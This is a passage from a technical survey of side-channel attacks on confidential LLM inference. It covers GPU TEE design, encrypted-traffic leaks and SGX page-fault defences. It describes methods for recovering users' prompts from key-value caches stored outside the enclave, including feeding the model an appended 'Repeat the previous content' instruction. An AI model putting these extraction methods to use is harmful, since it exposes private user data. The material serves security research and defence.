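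Speculative decoding speeds up replies by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them. Predictable text produces more correct guesses, so the service sends more tokens at once. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues showed that someone watching the network can detect this from the sizes of the encrypted packets (*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, 2024). They could identify prompts and responses with more than 50% accuracy even after padding every token to the same length. The host of a confidential virtual machine carries its network traffic, so it can see the same packet sizes without observing any memory.

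## What is known about accelerators

None of the experiments on confidential virtual machines described so far observed a GPU running. Jo and colleagues suggest that running the whole model on GPUs might defeat their attack, and Lee and colleagues assume that the host cannot see which parts of GPU memory a program uses. Both claims depend on how the GPU manages its memory. The public evidence about GPU memory management consists of NVIDIA's own documents, outside analyses of its software, and a few attacks on GPUs that were not in a protected mode.

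### How NVIDIA's confidential mode works

In the current version of NVIDIA's confidential mode, each GPU belongs entirely to one confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that only the driver inside that machine operates the GPU. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region. A firewall on PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU, keeps the host out of this region, and the units that do the calculations cannot read or write outside it. Separate copying units encrypt and decrypt data as they move it in and out.

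The memory chips that hold the plaintext data sit in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues point out that tapping the connections there would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to stop an attacker who manages to tap them. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this memory, but NVIDIA's paper mentions new encryption only on the GPU's links to other GPUs and to the CPU. The disagreement matters little for page-access attacks, because encrypting memory contents does not hide which addresses a program uses.

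Encrypted data pass between the virtual machine and the GPU through shared "bounce buffers". The sender encrypts each message with a counter that changes every time, so the same data look different whenever they cross, and the GPU rejects an old message if the host sends it again. HyperTheft and Relocate-Vote could recognize repeated values because AMD's memory encryption has no such counter. The encryption takes time, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured about 10 GB per second on this path, or 72% of the rate at which one processor core can encrypt.

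Blackwell GPUs and some newer CPUs are designed to encrypt the link itself, so the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver did not yet support this in early 2026.

The virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine before using it. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at manufacture. The GPU uses a second key, derived from the first, to sign a report of 64 measurements, mostly hashes of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine compares the measurements with values NVIDIA publishes, and the GPU runs programs only after this check succeeds. The user must also trust the CPU's attestation, which researchers have undermined with physical attacks.

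Models too large for one GPU run on several, connected by links called NVLink. Hopper GPUs send data over these links unencrypted for speed, so anyone who could tap the links inside the server could read a model's intermediate results. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data sent over NVLink.

### Who controls the GPU's page tables

A GPU translates addresses much as a CPU does, with its own page tables, TLBs and page faults. A controlled-channel attack works only if someone outside the TEE can influence the page tables it uses. On SGX the host writes them, and on TDX the host can request that the TDX Module block a page. NVIDIA's confidential mode lets the host do neither to GPU memory, because the driver that manages this memory runs inside the confidential virtual machine.

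Gu and colleagues traced the driver's commands on an H100, a Hopper GPU. The driver encrypts the commands that write page-table entries, and the GPU decrypts and executes them within the protected region. When a program on the GPU touches an unavailable page, the GPU encrypts the details of the fault and sends them to the same driver.

The host can still see a pointer that advances whenever the GPU reports a fault, so it can count faults but cannot learn their addresses. In the genome program example, a single fault revealed the patient's result only because the host had chosen which page to make unavailable, which it cannot do on the GPU. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because GPU faults are rare.

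| Resource | What the host can do in the confidential mode |
|---|---|
| GPU page tables | Nothing directly; the guest's driver changes them with encrypted commands |
| GPU page faults | Count them, but not read their addresses |
| Protected GPU memory | Nothing; the firewall blocks access |
| GPU performance counters | Nothing; the GPU turns them off |
| Bounce buffers | Read and alter them, although most of the contents are encrypted |
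| I/O page tables, which control the GPU's access to CPU memory | Configure them, but they cover only memory that the guest shares |
| The virtual machine's own pages on the CPU | Observe which ones it uses, as in the attacks on TDX |
| Processor time, power and GPU assignment | Interrupt, delay, disconnect or switch off |

The firewall also hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read the whole register area, about 4.2 million positions, as a hostile host would. Turning on the confidential mode reduced the number of positions that returned a non-zero value from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA has not publicly documented most of the registers that remain visible, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why the host can still read them.

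This account of the page tables is credible but incomplete. Gu and colleagues could inspect NVIDIA's open-source drivers but not the GPU's firmware, and they worked out some of its functions from patents. They tested only the H100, and only one GPU at a time.

### What the encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but not its timing, its direction or its approximate size. Earlier researchers had reconstructed neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. Gu and colleagues examined what remains visible now that NVIDIA encrypts the traffic, and found several smaller leaks:

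- The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves their headers readable. The host can follow when the driver issues commands and can sometimes infer their type. It can also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them.
- Among 4,394 small transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing reveals a rough size even where the size itself is hidden.
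- When the driver erases GPU memory, it signs the commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can see that memory is being freed.

These leaks concern the driver's management tasks, and Gu and colleagues did not recover any user data from them. The path that carries prompts, weights and GPU programs matters most for inference. NVIDIA's software for that path is closed, and Gu and colleagues recorded its security as unknown. They could see which encryption keys the software requested, but had to infer how it used them.

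During inference, the virtual machine sends token IDs to the GPU and reads back a result for each new token. A host that watches these transfers could probably estimate how many tokens a reply contains and how fast the model produces them, at least when the service handles one request at a time. Someone watching the network can often learn the same from packet sizes. No known study has measured how much the GPU transfers leak in confidential mode.

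Everything that runs on the CPU remains open to page and cache observations, beginning with the tokenizer.

### Key-value caches outside the GPU

While a language model works, it stores two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, called a key and a value, so that it does not have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes:

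2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or half a mebibyte per token

A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore takes up 2 GiB, and a busy service handles many conversations at once. Operators can free GPU memory by moving caches to CPU memory or to disk.

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if an operator stores these caches unencrypted outside the TEE. They assumed that the attacker is the service provider, which has both the caches and the model's weights, and described three ways to recover the prompt.

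One is to undo the calculation. Leaving aside an adjustment for the token's position, the model computes the key *k* by multiplying the layer's input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. If *W* has an inverse, the attacker can calculate the input:

*x* = *k* *W*⁻¹

In the first layer, *x* identifies the token directly. In deeper layers, it mixes information from several tokens and is much harder to turn back into text. The method also fails on many newer models, including Llama 3, because their non-square matrices compress the input into a shorter list, so many inputs could have produced the same key.

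Another method works on any layer and requires no inversion. For each position, the attacker runs likely tokens through a copy of the model and keeps the one whose cache entry best matches the stolen entry. This resembles how Jo and colleagues matched tokens to activation patterns, but a cache entry contains thousands of precise numbers instead of a hundred yes-or-no observations, which should leave far fewer tokens that look alike.

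In the third method, the attacker appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and lets the model continue generating text.

None of these methods breaks a GPU TEE, because the operator has already put the data outside it. Luo and colleagues argue that confidential services do this deliberately, since encrypting such large caches would be too slow. Their proposed defence, KV-Cloak, disguises the cache with secret matrix operations and shuffling, and usually adds less than 1% to latency. Researchers have broken several mathematical disguises for model weights, so standard encryption is the safer choice where a service can tolerate the delay. Moving a 2 GiB cache takes about 0.2 seconds at the 10 GB per second measured on Blackwell. That may be acceptable when a user returns to an old conversation, but not for every token.

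Encrypting a cache does not hide its size. Luo and colleagues note that a common memory manager, PagedAttention, stores caches in blocks of 16 tokens by default. For Llama-2-7b each block would take up 8 MiB, so the number of blocks would reveal the length of a conversation to within 16 tokens.

### Weights and pages that move on demand

Operators can also run a model that is too large for the GPU by leaving some of its weights in CPU memory. If the CPU does the calculations for those weights, the host may learn which ones it used by observing the CPU's page accesses. Jo and colleagues estimated that prompts would remain recoverable for most of their models with half the neurons on the GPU.

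Alternatively, the virtual machine can send the weights to the GPU when it needs them. If it sends every layer in the same order for every prompt, the transfers do not depend on the text. With a mixture-of-experts model, it could send only the experts that the router has chosen. It would then have to read those experts from its private memory to encrypt them, and on TDX the host can observe which private pages it reads. The choice of experts could therefore leak even though the GPU does all the calculations. Nuriyev and Kulp showed how much text such choices can reveal, but no known experiment has captured them from a confidential GPU service. Keeping the most frequently chosen experts on the GPU would hide when the router chooses them, but would still expose its other choices.

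Demand paging may let the host see some of any program's memory accesses. NVIDIA offers a system that automatically moves pages between CPU and GPU memory when either processor needs them. In confidential mode, the system encrypts each page and sends it through a bounce buffer. The host still cannot access the GPU's page tables, but the virtual machine's driver must read each page that moves from private CPU memory, and the host may be able to see that access.

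*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) provides the closest published evidence on page movement. It studies NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of CPU memory. After 256 accesses, by default, it notifies the driver, which moves the data to GPU memory in 64 KB pages. Customers who share the GPU also share these counters and the driver, even when NVIDIA's partitioning feature gives each customer a separate part of the GPU.

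The attacker, an ordinary customer in one partition, measured delays in the movement of its own pages. From these delays it could identify a neighbour's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens the model processed with an average error of 4.6, but it did not recover any text. NVIDIA replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share the NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attack does not depend on sharing the connection.

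The experiment shows that the timing of page movements can reveal which model is running and how much text it processes. The result does not apply directly to a GPU TEE, because the GPU was not in confidential mode, where one virtual machine has the whole GPU and its own driver. Gu and colleagues also found that, on the H100, NVIDIA reuses the counters' registers in confidential mode for the pointer that reports faults, so the same mechanism may not work there at all.

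*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how separate GPUs can also affect each other through the host memory they share. The attacker there, too, is another customer, not the host of a GPU TEE.

### No published controlled-channel attack on a GPU TEE

As of early December 2026, no known public work has adapted a controlled-channel attack to a GPU TEE. A good reason for this is that the design takes control of the GPU's page tables away from the host. But the absence of a published attack adds little further evidence that GPU TEEs resist such attacks.

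In the three years between Google's review of TDX and *TDXRay*, nobody had recovered a prompt through TDX's page accesses, although the weakness was already in print.

GPUs are also harder to study. Much of NVIDIA's software and all of the GPU's firmware are closed, the hardware is expensive, and the confidential mode turns off the performance counters that researchers normally use. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey written while NVIDIA was still developing the necessary software, warned that weaknesses known from earlier GPUs might affect the H100 but could not establish whether they did.

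In NVIDIA's discussion of side channels, Nertney and Mandakolathur cover the server's remote-management controller, the debugging port and the performance counters, all of which the GPU closes or restricts. They do not discuss what the size and timing of encrypted transfers might reveal.

Researchers have found leaks through the caches and TLBs of GPUs running outside confidential mode. According to Gu and colleagues, such attacks usually require the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. Giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine removes that opportunity unless the attacker first breaks into that machine. A future mode that let several customers share a confidential GPU would need a new analysis.

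### Other accelerators

Each maker decides who manages its accelerator's memory, so NVIDIA's design is weak evidence about other makers' chips. Google runs confidential services on its own TPUs, and Apple runs its Private Cloud Compute service on servers with its own processors. None of the attacks described so far targeted either. Apple makes the chip, writes the operating system and runs the service, so its users need protection from the operator of the whole system, whereas NVIDIA's design separates a customer's virtual machine from a cloud company's host software.

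Academic designs are more varied. Gu and colleagues cite TEEs for intelligence processing units (IPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), two kinds of AI chip that researchers have had more freedom to modify than NVIDIA's GPUs. Two earlier designs illustrate the difficulty of modifying GPUs. Graviton's developers could test their changes only by emulation, and HIX did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

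The location of an accelerator's memory matters as much as who controls the page tables. The attack on custom image-recognition chips mentioned earlier recovered weights from memory addresses even though the memory was encrypted. An attacker who can tap the connection between an accelerator and separate memory chips can see addresses without needing page faults. Putting the memory in the same package as the accelerator makes tapping much harder.

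### Models held on the GPU and models split with the CPU

If the whole model and its key-value cache stay in protected GPU memory, the host has no known way to observe which weights, experts or cache entries the model uses. This should prevent most of the leaks found in models that skip work. The remaining leaks come from text handling on the CPU and from the lengths and timing of requests, so an oblivious tokenizer and padded transfers would address more of the known risk than changes to the model.

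When a model is split between the GPU and CPU, each part that leaves the GPU needs a separate check. Cached data must be encrypted, and the order in which the CPU reads weights must not depend on the text. Reading them in a fixed order is secure but slow. Half of Llama-2-7b's weights take up about 7 GB, so sending them through the encrypted path would take about 0.7 seconds for each step of a reply. Sending only the weights that the current text needs would be much faster, but the host could then observe memory accesses that depend on the text.

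## Prototype defences for enclaves under continuing attack

Defences against controlled-channel attacks on SGX enclaves are either reactive, stopping the program when they detect signs of an attack, or proactive, removing what the host could observe so that the program can keep running during an attack. Reactive defences usually add less overhead, but they are a poor fit for a service that has to stay available on an untrusted host.

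### Detecting an attack and stopping the program

After an interruption, SGX normally resumes an enclave exactly where it stopped, and the program cannot detect that it was interrupted. T-SGX and Déjà Vu, two reactive defences from 2017, address this with Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), a processor feature that runs a piece of code as a transaction. The processor holds the code's changes in its cache and makes them permanent only if the code finishes. If an interrupt or page fault arrives first, the processor aborts the transaction, discards the changes and jumps to a routine inside the program.

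T-SGX wraps the enclave's code in TSX transactions and destroys the enclave if the same transaction aborts more than five times. Déjà Vu uses TSX in a separate thread to build a clock, which the enclave checks as it runs. If a stretch of code took much longer than expected, the host has probably interrupted it.

Strackx and Piessens argue that neither approach is enough. The enclave cannot detect some attacks, because the host can read the marks in the page table from another processor core without interrupting the enclave. A run with no fault can also leak information, as the genome program showed.

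Harmless interruptions are common too, and their rate varies widely. To measure it, Strackx and Piessens ran an endless loop inside a transaction on a reserved processor core and directed device interrupts to other cores. On an idle machine, interrupts aborted about 980 transactions per second. When the other cores were compiling a large program, the rate rose to 79,067. A limit set for an idle machine would therefore shut down the enclave on a busy one, and raising the limit to prevent this would let an attacker interrupt the enclave many more times.

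Stopping the program does not end the attack either. The host can restart the enclave and combine what leaks from each run, so if each run reveals the answer to one question before the enclave stops, twenty runs reveal twenty answers. An enclave can often replace an encryption key that may have leaked, but Strackx and Piessens found it unclear how any restart policy could protect data that cannot be replaced, such as a patient's genome.

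Detection still has some value, since the original attacks caused millions of faults and would be easy to catch. It is weakest against a host that needs only one or two observations.

### Loading the TLB before handling secrets

In *The Heisenberg Defense*, Strackx and Piessens gave up trying to tell attacks from harmless interruptions. Their defence relies on the TLB, which hides the enclave's use of any page whose translation it already holds. A protected enclave works like this:

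- The host starts or resumes the enclave, and SGX clears the TLB.
- Before handling any secret, the enclave accesses every page whose use could reveal something, in a fixed order. The host can watch this.
- The enclave does its real work, using the translations already in the TLB.
- If the host interrupts, SGX clears the TLB again, and the enclave repeats the loading step before it continues.

For every patient, the enclave in the genome program would load the page that describes the disorder. If the host had made that page unavailable, the fault would occur during loading, whether or not the patient had the mutation. The enclave could not start work on the genome until the host restored the page.

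The enclave reads a value from each writable page and writes it back, because the host could allow reads but forbid writes, which would make a later write fault. On each code page, it finds a return instruction and calls it. These accesses also set the page table's accessed and dirty bits. The processor won't set them again while the page's translation stays in the TLB, so the host learns nothing by clearing them from another core.

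Let *P* be the fixed sequence of pages that the enclave loads. If the host interrupts the enclave *m* times after loading is complete, it observes *m* + 1 copies of *P*:

*T*(*x*) = *P*, *P*, …, *P*

Nothing in *P* depends on the secret *x*, so an attacker who repeatedly interrupts the enclave only collects more copies of the same list. The enclave can therefore always resume. Strackx and Piessens claim that page accesses will not leak "even a single bit" about the enclave's internal state. The claim does not cover running time, which could still depend on the secret.

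### The two requirements

The defence requires that the enclave can always run its loading code before it handles secrets, and that the host cannot observe its page accesses afterwards.

Running the loading code first is easy when a program calls an enclave, because SGX allows entry only at fixed points. It is harder when the enclave resumes after an interruption, because the host could interrupt the loading code itself over and over. If the enclave saved its progress each time, it would run out of the space set aside for saved states and get stuck.

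The hardware version solves this by adding one bit to the saved state. While that bit is set, the processor will not resume the enclave until a routine inside it has run. If the host interrupts the loading code, the enclave discards its progress and starts over, so it never runs out of space.

The main obstacle to the other requirement is hyper-threading, which lets one physical core run two threads at once with a shared TLB. A hostile thread could push the enclave's translations out of the TLB without interrupting the enclave. In the hardware version, both threads must be running the same enclave, and interrupting either one stops both. The software version needs hyper-threading switched off. Of the 189 SGX processors Intel had released at the time, 66 did not support hyper-threading. On the others, the enclave can confirm that it is off by checking a record of the machine's boot settings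 in a separate security chip.

The software version uses TSX to meet the first requirement on existing processors. It puts the sensitive code in transactions and loads the TLB at the start of each one. After an abort, it loads the TLB again and retries. Unlike T-SGX, it doesn't need to determine whether an attack caused the abort.

### What the Heisenberg defence leaves out

The protection covers only page accesses. Strackx and Piessens exclude cache attacks on the enclave's own memory, so a host that can watch cache lines may still see which table entry the program reads. They consider cache attacks a separate problem and note that any defence against them would also need to address page-table attacks.

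The other main limit is enclave size. The prototype's processor could hold 1,536 translations, enough to cover 6 MiB of memory with 4 KiB pages. A larger enclave could leave out pages whose use doesn't depend on the secret, but someone would first have to analyse the program to find them. If SGX supported 2 MiB pages, the same number of translations would cover 3 GiB. Enclaves above 96 MB could not fit entirely in the protected memory of the time, so they would always have leaked some information as pages moved in and out.

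Even 6 MiB is an upper bound, because a TLB divides its entries into groups and each translation can go only into a particular group. Intel had not published the rule for choosing the group, so Strackx and Piessens could only argue that neighbouring pages would probably go into different ones. The enclave must also avoid using memory outside the protected area after loading, because translations for that memory could displace its own.

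### Measured costs

Loading is cheap: at most 0.03 microseconds per page. At that rate, filling all 1,536 places takes about 46 microseconds.

To test a realistic program, Strackx and Piessens had FreeType, the font renderer from the original attacks, draw "Hello World!". Without protection, this took about 1.25 milliseconds. They repeated the test while the machine's other cores did different kinds of work.

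| Work on the other cores | Overhead, hardware version | Overhead, software version | Aborted transactions per drawing (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 299% | 13 |
| Writing to memory | 1.0% | 367% | 192 |
| Disk access | 4.9% | 395% | 538 |
| Compiling a large program | 8.4% | 3,147% | 10,777 |

The software version is slow even on an idle machine because it splits each drawing into more than 2,000 transactions and reloads the pages for each. Larger transactions would need less loading, but they are more likely to abort and might never finish on a busy machine. The results are also erratic. With slightly different settings, the overhead during compilation was 472% and there were only nine aborts. Strackx and Piessens attribute this to chance variation in the load.

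FreeType was also too large for full protection, because checking that a page is writable uses up space in the transaction and the program's 107 data pages did not fit. The researchers only read those pages instead, so a host could still have detected the first write to each.

The hardware figures come from an emulation. Strackx and Piessens could not change the processor, so they relied on cooperative software outside the enclave to run the loading code. A hostile host could skip that step. The low overheads are good evidence about speed, but nobody has tested the security of the hardware version on a real chip.

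### Designs that change how the processor handles page faults

The Heisenberg defence assumes that the sensitive pages can all be in memory together. Orenbach, Baumann and Silberstein (2020), in *Autarky*, considered enclaves that need more memory than the host can give them. Someone then has to choose which pages to move out, and under SGX that is the host. Autarky lets the enclave choose, and makes three changes to the processor:

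- The processor reports the same address for every page fault in the enclave, so the host learns that a fault occurred but not where.
- After a fault, the processor refuses to resume the enclave until the enclave's own fault-handling code has run.
- The processor accepts a page-table entry only if its marks for use and writing are already set, so the host cannot clear them and wait for them to reappear.

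Software inside the enclave keeps track of which pages should be in memory. If one of them causes a fault, the software treats the fault as an attack and stops the program.

This makes Autarky partly reactive, and it would not protect the genome program. The host could make only the page with the description unavailable. The enclave would then stop if the patient had the mutation and finish otherwise. Hiding the fault's address would not help, because only one page could have caused the fault. Orenbach and colleagues acknowledge both leaks but consider them too slow to matter, and assume that a trusted party would notice repeated restarts. That is reasonable when the secret is a long text, but here a single run would reveal whether the patient has the mutation.

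An enclave's ordinary paging can also leak information, so Orenbach and colleagues offer three ways to manage it. The safest is oblivious RAM, which keeps shuffling and re-encrypting data so that the locations a program accesses reveal nothing about which items it uses. A method with less overhead moves pages in clusters. If each cluster has 10 pages and the program looks up 256-byte items at random, an attacker who sees a cluster arrive has a 256 / (10 × 4,096), or about 0.6%, chance of guessing the item. The chance is higher if the program uses some items much more often than others. The weakest method lets the program move pages freely but stops it if page faults become too frequent.

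Clusters suit some of the programs from the original attacks. For a spell checker with 15 dictionaries, Orenbach and colleagues made each dictionary a cluster. The host could then see which language a user was checking but not which words. The job took 25% longer, mostly because of the time spent loading dictionaries. FreeType fitted in memory and ran at full speed.

Rate-limited paging added an average of 6% overhead across 14 programs. Orenbach and colleagues estimated that the processor changes alone would add less than 0.1%. They had no processor with these changes, so they could use their prototype to measure speed, but it is still vulnerable to the attack. Autarky also leaves the page tables in memory that the host controls, so an attacker can watch the processor's caches to see which entries the processor reads.

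*ShieldMMU* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2025) is designed to keep faults that the host induces from reaching the host. It keeps a protected record of each page's location and whether the page is in memory. The record is a hash tree, in which each level contains short fingerprints of the level below, so any change shows up at the top. When the processor finds a page marked as unavailable, it checks the record. If the host has changed the mark, the processor restores it and continues without sending the host a fault. If the page really is missing, the host receives the fault as usual.

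Liu and colleagues tested this defence in a simulator. Most standard benchmark programs slowed down by less than 1% when not under attack, but a program under attack took about twice as long as it did without the defence. In the largest test, the defence reduced the number of accesses an attack revealed from 498 to seven.

A more basic weakness is that a hostile host can actually move a page out of memory, which produces a fault that ShieldMMU treats as legitimate. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers avoid this because it is slow, and in their simulation it took about 500 times as long as just changing the mark. But the genome attack needs to move only one page. ShieldMMU also addresses only page faults, not attacks that use the page table's marks or the processor's caches.

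### AEX-Notify and TLBlur

Intel has since built much of the hardware needed to meet the first Heisenberg requirement. Its SGX extension, AEX-Notify, lets an enclave run its own code whenever the host resumes it after an interruption. *TLBlur*, a 2025 paper by Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues, reports that the extension is available on Xeon server processors from the Sapphire Rapids generation onward, and through updates on all earlier Xeons that support SGX.

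Intel uses AEX-Notify to prevent single-stepping. Code in its development kit works out which pages the next instruction needs and loads their translations, along with those of two pages around the program's current working data. The next instruction then runs so quickly that the host can no longer time an interrupt to arrive right after it. AEX-Notify does not hide the pages the program uses later. Vanoverloop and colleagues repeated the attack on the image decoder libjpeg with AEX-Notify on and could still recognise the pictures.

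TLBlur uses the same extension to load many more pages. Heisenberg loads every page whose use depends on a secret, but a large program may have too many such pages, and its developer may not know which they are. TLBlur instead loads recently used pages, on the assumption that the program will soon reuse them. A modified compiler adds code that records each access in a table with one entry per page. After an interruption, the enclave finds the *N* most recently used pages and loads them before it resumes. The search takes the same time whatever the table contains, because the host could otherwise watch it to learn which pages were used recently.

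Suppose a program processes a secret key digit by digit, with its main loop on page A, squaring on page B and multiplication on page C. It uses page C only when the digit is 1:

| | Pages the host sees |
|---|---|
| Digit is 1, no defence | A, B, A, C, A |
| Digit is 0, no defence | A, B, A |
| Whole key, TLBlur with *N* of at least 3 | A, B, C |

The host sees each page once and then nothing more, however long the key is. It cannot tell which digits were 1.

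TLBlur does not hide the first use of each page, because its table contains only pages the program has already used. It would therefore not protect the genome program, since the page with the description would not be in the table until the enclave called the function, and by then the host would have seen the fault. TLBlur works well against attacks that infer a secret from a long pattern of repeated accesses, but poorly when a single access reveals the secret.

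For libjpeg, loading 30 pages was enough to hide everything except the number of 8 × 8 pixel blocks in the image. A 1,600 × 1,000 pixel image has 25,000 blocks, which could be arranged in 24 different rectangles, so the host would not know the image's dimensions. This result comes from recorded page accesses and a simulated TLB, because Intel does not publish the rules that the real one follows.

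Recording the accesses made programs 2.24 times slower on average. The increase ranged from 10% for a password-hashing function to almost five times for a version of AES that reads its tables constantly. Vanoverloop and colleagues allowed another 25% for interruptions, bringing the average slowdown to 2.8 times (2.24 × 1.25). The allowance assumes one interruption per million processor cycles, each adding 250,000 cycles to search the table and load the pages. That was the time measured for an enclave of 8,192 pages (32 MiB), and it grows in proportion to the enclave's size.

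The prototype supports only single-threaded programs. It does not record accesses by hand-written assembly code or by instructions that process several numbers at once. Like the software version of Heisenberg, it requires hyper-threading to be turned off and does not protect against cache attacks.

### Making every run look alike

All these defences try to hide the program's pattern of accesses from the host. Another approach is to change the pattern itself. Shinde and colleagues did this in 2016 with a compiler that makes a program access every page it might need, in the same order for every input. In the EdDSA example, the program would access the pages for an addition at every digit, whether or not the digit called for one.

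They define their goal, page-fault obliviousness, by comparing a machine that has barely enough memory for the next instruction with one that never runs out and so has no page faults. Any two inputs that an attacker can tell apart on the first machine must also be possible to tell apart on the second. The program may still leak through other channels, such as its total running time.

Applied mechanically, this made cryptographic routines 705 times slower on average and 4,000 times slower at worst. Optimizations tailored to each routine with its developer's help reduced the worst overhead to 29%. The developer also has to mark the secrets in the source code. Strackx and Piessens add that the method assumes a host can withdraw a page only after a fault, so it does not cover a host that interrupts the program at other times.

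*Klotski* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) automates the process with oblivious RAM. Its compiler divides a program's code and data into 2 KB blocks, and software in the enclave copies blocks as needed into two small working areas, one for code and one for data. If each area is a single page, the program always uses one page for code and another for data, so the host cannot tell from those accesses what the program is doing. The oblivious RAM hides which block the program fetches next, though not necessarily how many it fetches.

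With single-page areas, the average overhead on a set of benchmarks was about 1,000%. Quadrupling the areas to 16 KB reduced it to 346%, but the program then used several pages, and the order in which it used them could leak information. When Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the attack on FreeType, the attacker identified 0.04% of words with 16 KB areas and 8.4% with 64 KB areas. They made the attack easier by signalling when each drawing started and ended, and by leaving out the regular reshuffling that Klotski offers for larger areas. Reshuffling makes patterns from earlier runs less useful to the attacker, but in a test with a small web server and 64 KB areas, it raised the overhead from 48% to 153%.

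*DR.SGX* (Brasser, Capkun and colleagues, 2017) shuffles data in much smaller pieces. Its compiler uses a secret key to scatter the enclave's data around memory in 64-byte blocks, the size of a cache line. The host can still observe every access, but the address no longer reveals what is stored there. This also gives some protection against cache attacks, which most of the other defences do not cover.

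An attacker can work out the shuffled layout over time. For example, if the program fills a table in a known order when it starts, the host can note where each entry goes. Brasser and colleagues therefore reshuffle the data at intervals. Without reshuffling, they report a figure of 4.36×, which is an overhead of about 340% if it means total time or 440% if it means added time. With reshuffling, the figure rises to between 5× and 11×. How often a program needs reshuffling depends on how soon its secret accesses follow the predictable ones. DR.SGX does not hide which code runs, so it would not protect the genome program, where the function call reveals the result.

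### Which defences can run today

T-SGX, Déjà Vu and the software version of Heisenberg depend on TSX, which Vanoverloop and colleagues describe as scarce and deprecated on newer processors. The hardware version of Heisenberg, Autarky and ShieldMMU need processors that nobody sells. ShieldMMU changes how the processor looks up pages, which software cannot do, although Liu and colleagues write that it is easy to deploy on existing SGX processors.

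| Defence | What it needs | Can it run on current SGX processors? | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SGX | TSX | Only where TSX is still available | About 50% on average |
| Déjà Vu | TSX | Only where TSX is still available | 1 to 4% |
| Heisenberg, software version | TSX, no hyper-threading | Only where TSX is still available | 299 to 3,147% for FreeType |
| Heisenberg, hardware version | Changes to SGX | No, emulated | 0.7 to 8.4% for FreeType |
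| Autarky | Changes to SGX | No, partial prototype | Near zero without paging; 6% with rate-limited paging |
| ShieldMMU | Changes to page lookup | No, simulated | Mostly under 1%; about 100% under attack |
| Intel's single-stepping protection | AEX-Notify | Yes, on Xeon | About 13,000 cycles per interruption |
| TLBlur | AEX-Notify, a modified compiler | Yes, on Xeon | 180% on average |
| Shinde and colleagues | A modified compiler, marked secrets | In principle; no public version | Up to 29% after manual optimization |
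| Klotski | A modified compiler | Yes | 346 to 1,022% on benchmarks |
| DR.SGX | A modified compiler | Yes | Several hundred per cent |

The figures come from different programs and machines, so small differences between them mean little.

AEX-Notify also makes Heisenberg's approach more practical for small enclaves. According to Vanoverloop and colleagues, the easiest case is an enclave whose sensitive pages all fit in the TLB, because its resumption code can load them all. The Xeon they used holds 2,048 translations, enough for at most 8 MiB. For anything larger, the developer has to know which pages matter, leave some accesses visible, or accept the overhead of oblivious execution.

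## Whether those defences carry over to inference

No published study has tried the SGX defences on a confidential virtual machine that serves a language model. Their effectiveness there has to be inferred from what they require, how TDX behaves and how much data needs protection. Any argument below that doesn't cite a study is an inference of this kind.

The most promising defence is Heisenberg, because it lets a program continue while the attacker is present. It loads the translation of every sensitive page into the TLB before the program handles secrets. It can protect inference only if the guest can run its own code after every interruption, the sensitive pages fit in the TLB, and the host cannot get the same information from the caches.

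### Running code after an interruption

Confidential virtual machines do not meet the first condition. When the host interrupts a guest and later resumes it, the guest continues from where it stopped and cannot detect the interruption. The guest operating system's interrupt handlers do not run when the guest tries to access a page that the host has blocked.

SGX enclaves had the same limitation until Intel introduced AEX-Notify. Vanoverloop and colleagues write that confidential virtual machines typically have no equivalent. They cite a 2024 proposal to add one, called "TDExit-Notify", to TDX, and say AMD would need a firmware update to do the same.

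Such a feature might be easier to add to TDX than it was to SGX, because every switch between host and guest already passes through the TDX Module, which Intel can update. Strackx and Piessens describe a trusted layer in this position as a prime location for defences against side channels. The guest's operating system would also have to be changed to run the loading code before returning to the interrupted program.

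With such a feature, the reasoning behind preloading would also apply to TDX. Jo and colleagues explain that when the host blocks a page, it must stop every processor core running the guest, and each core discards its old translations before resuming. The host therefore cannot withdraw a loaded page without interrupting the guest, which would then load its pages again. Each core has its own TLB, so a guest with 16 virtual processors, like the one in their experiment, would have to load the pages on every core.

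The software version of Heisenberg detects interruptions through TSX and needs no new notification feature. At least some current server processors still have TSX, since Hornetz and colleagues used it for one of their cache measurements. But this version of Heisenberg was slow even on an idle machine, and nobody has tried it with a tokenizer in a TDX guest.

### Fitting the sensitive pages in the TLB

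Vanoverloop and colleagues list the TLB sizes of a recent server processor, the Intel Xeon Silver 4410Y. Its main TLB can hold 2,048 translations for 4 KiB pages, but only 1,024 of those entries can hold translations for 2 MiB pages. Other processors may differ.

The tokenizer attack on Llama 3.2 monitored 2,175 pages of vocabulary entries, or about 8.5 MiB. The attack on models that skip inactive weights monitored the matrix that shrinks each layer's list of neuron outputs. In Llama-2-7b, each layer has 11,008 neurons, each neuron's weights fill two pages, and there are 32 layers:

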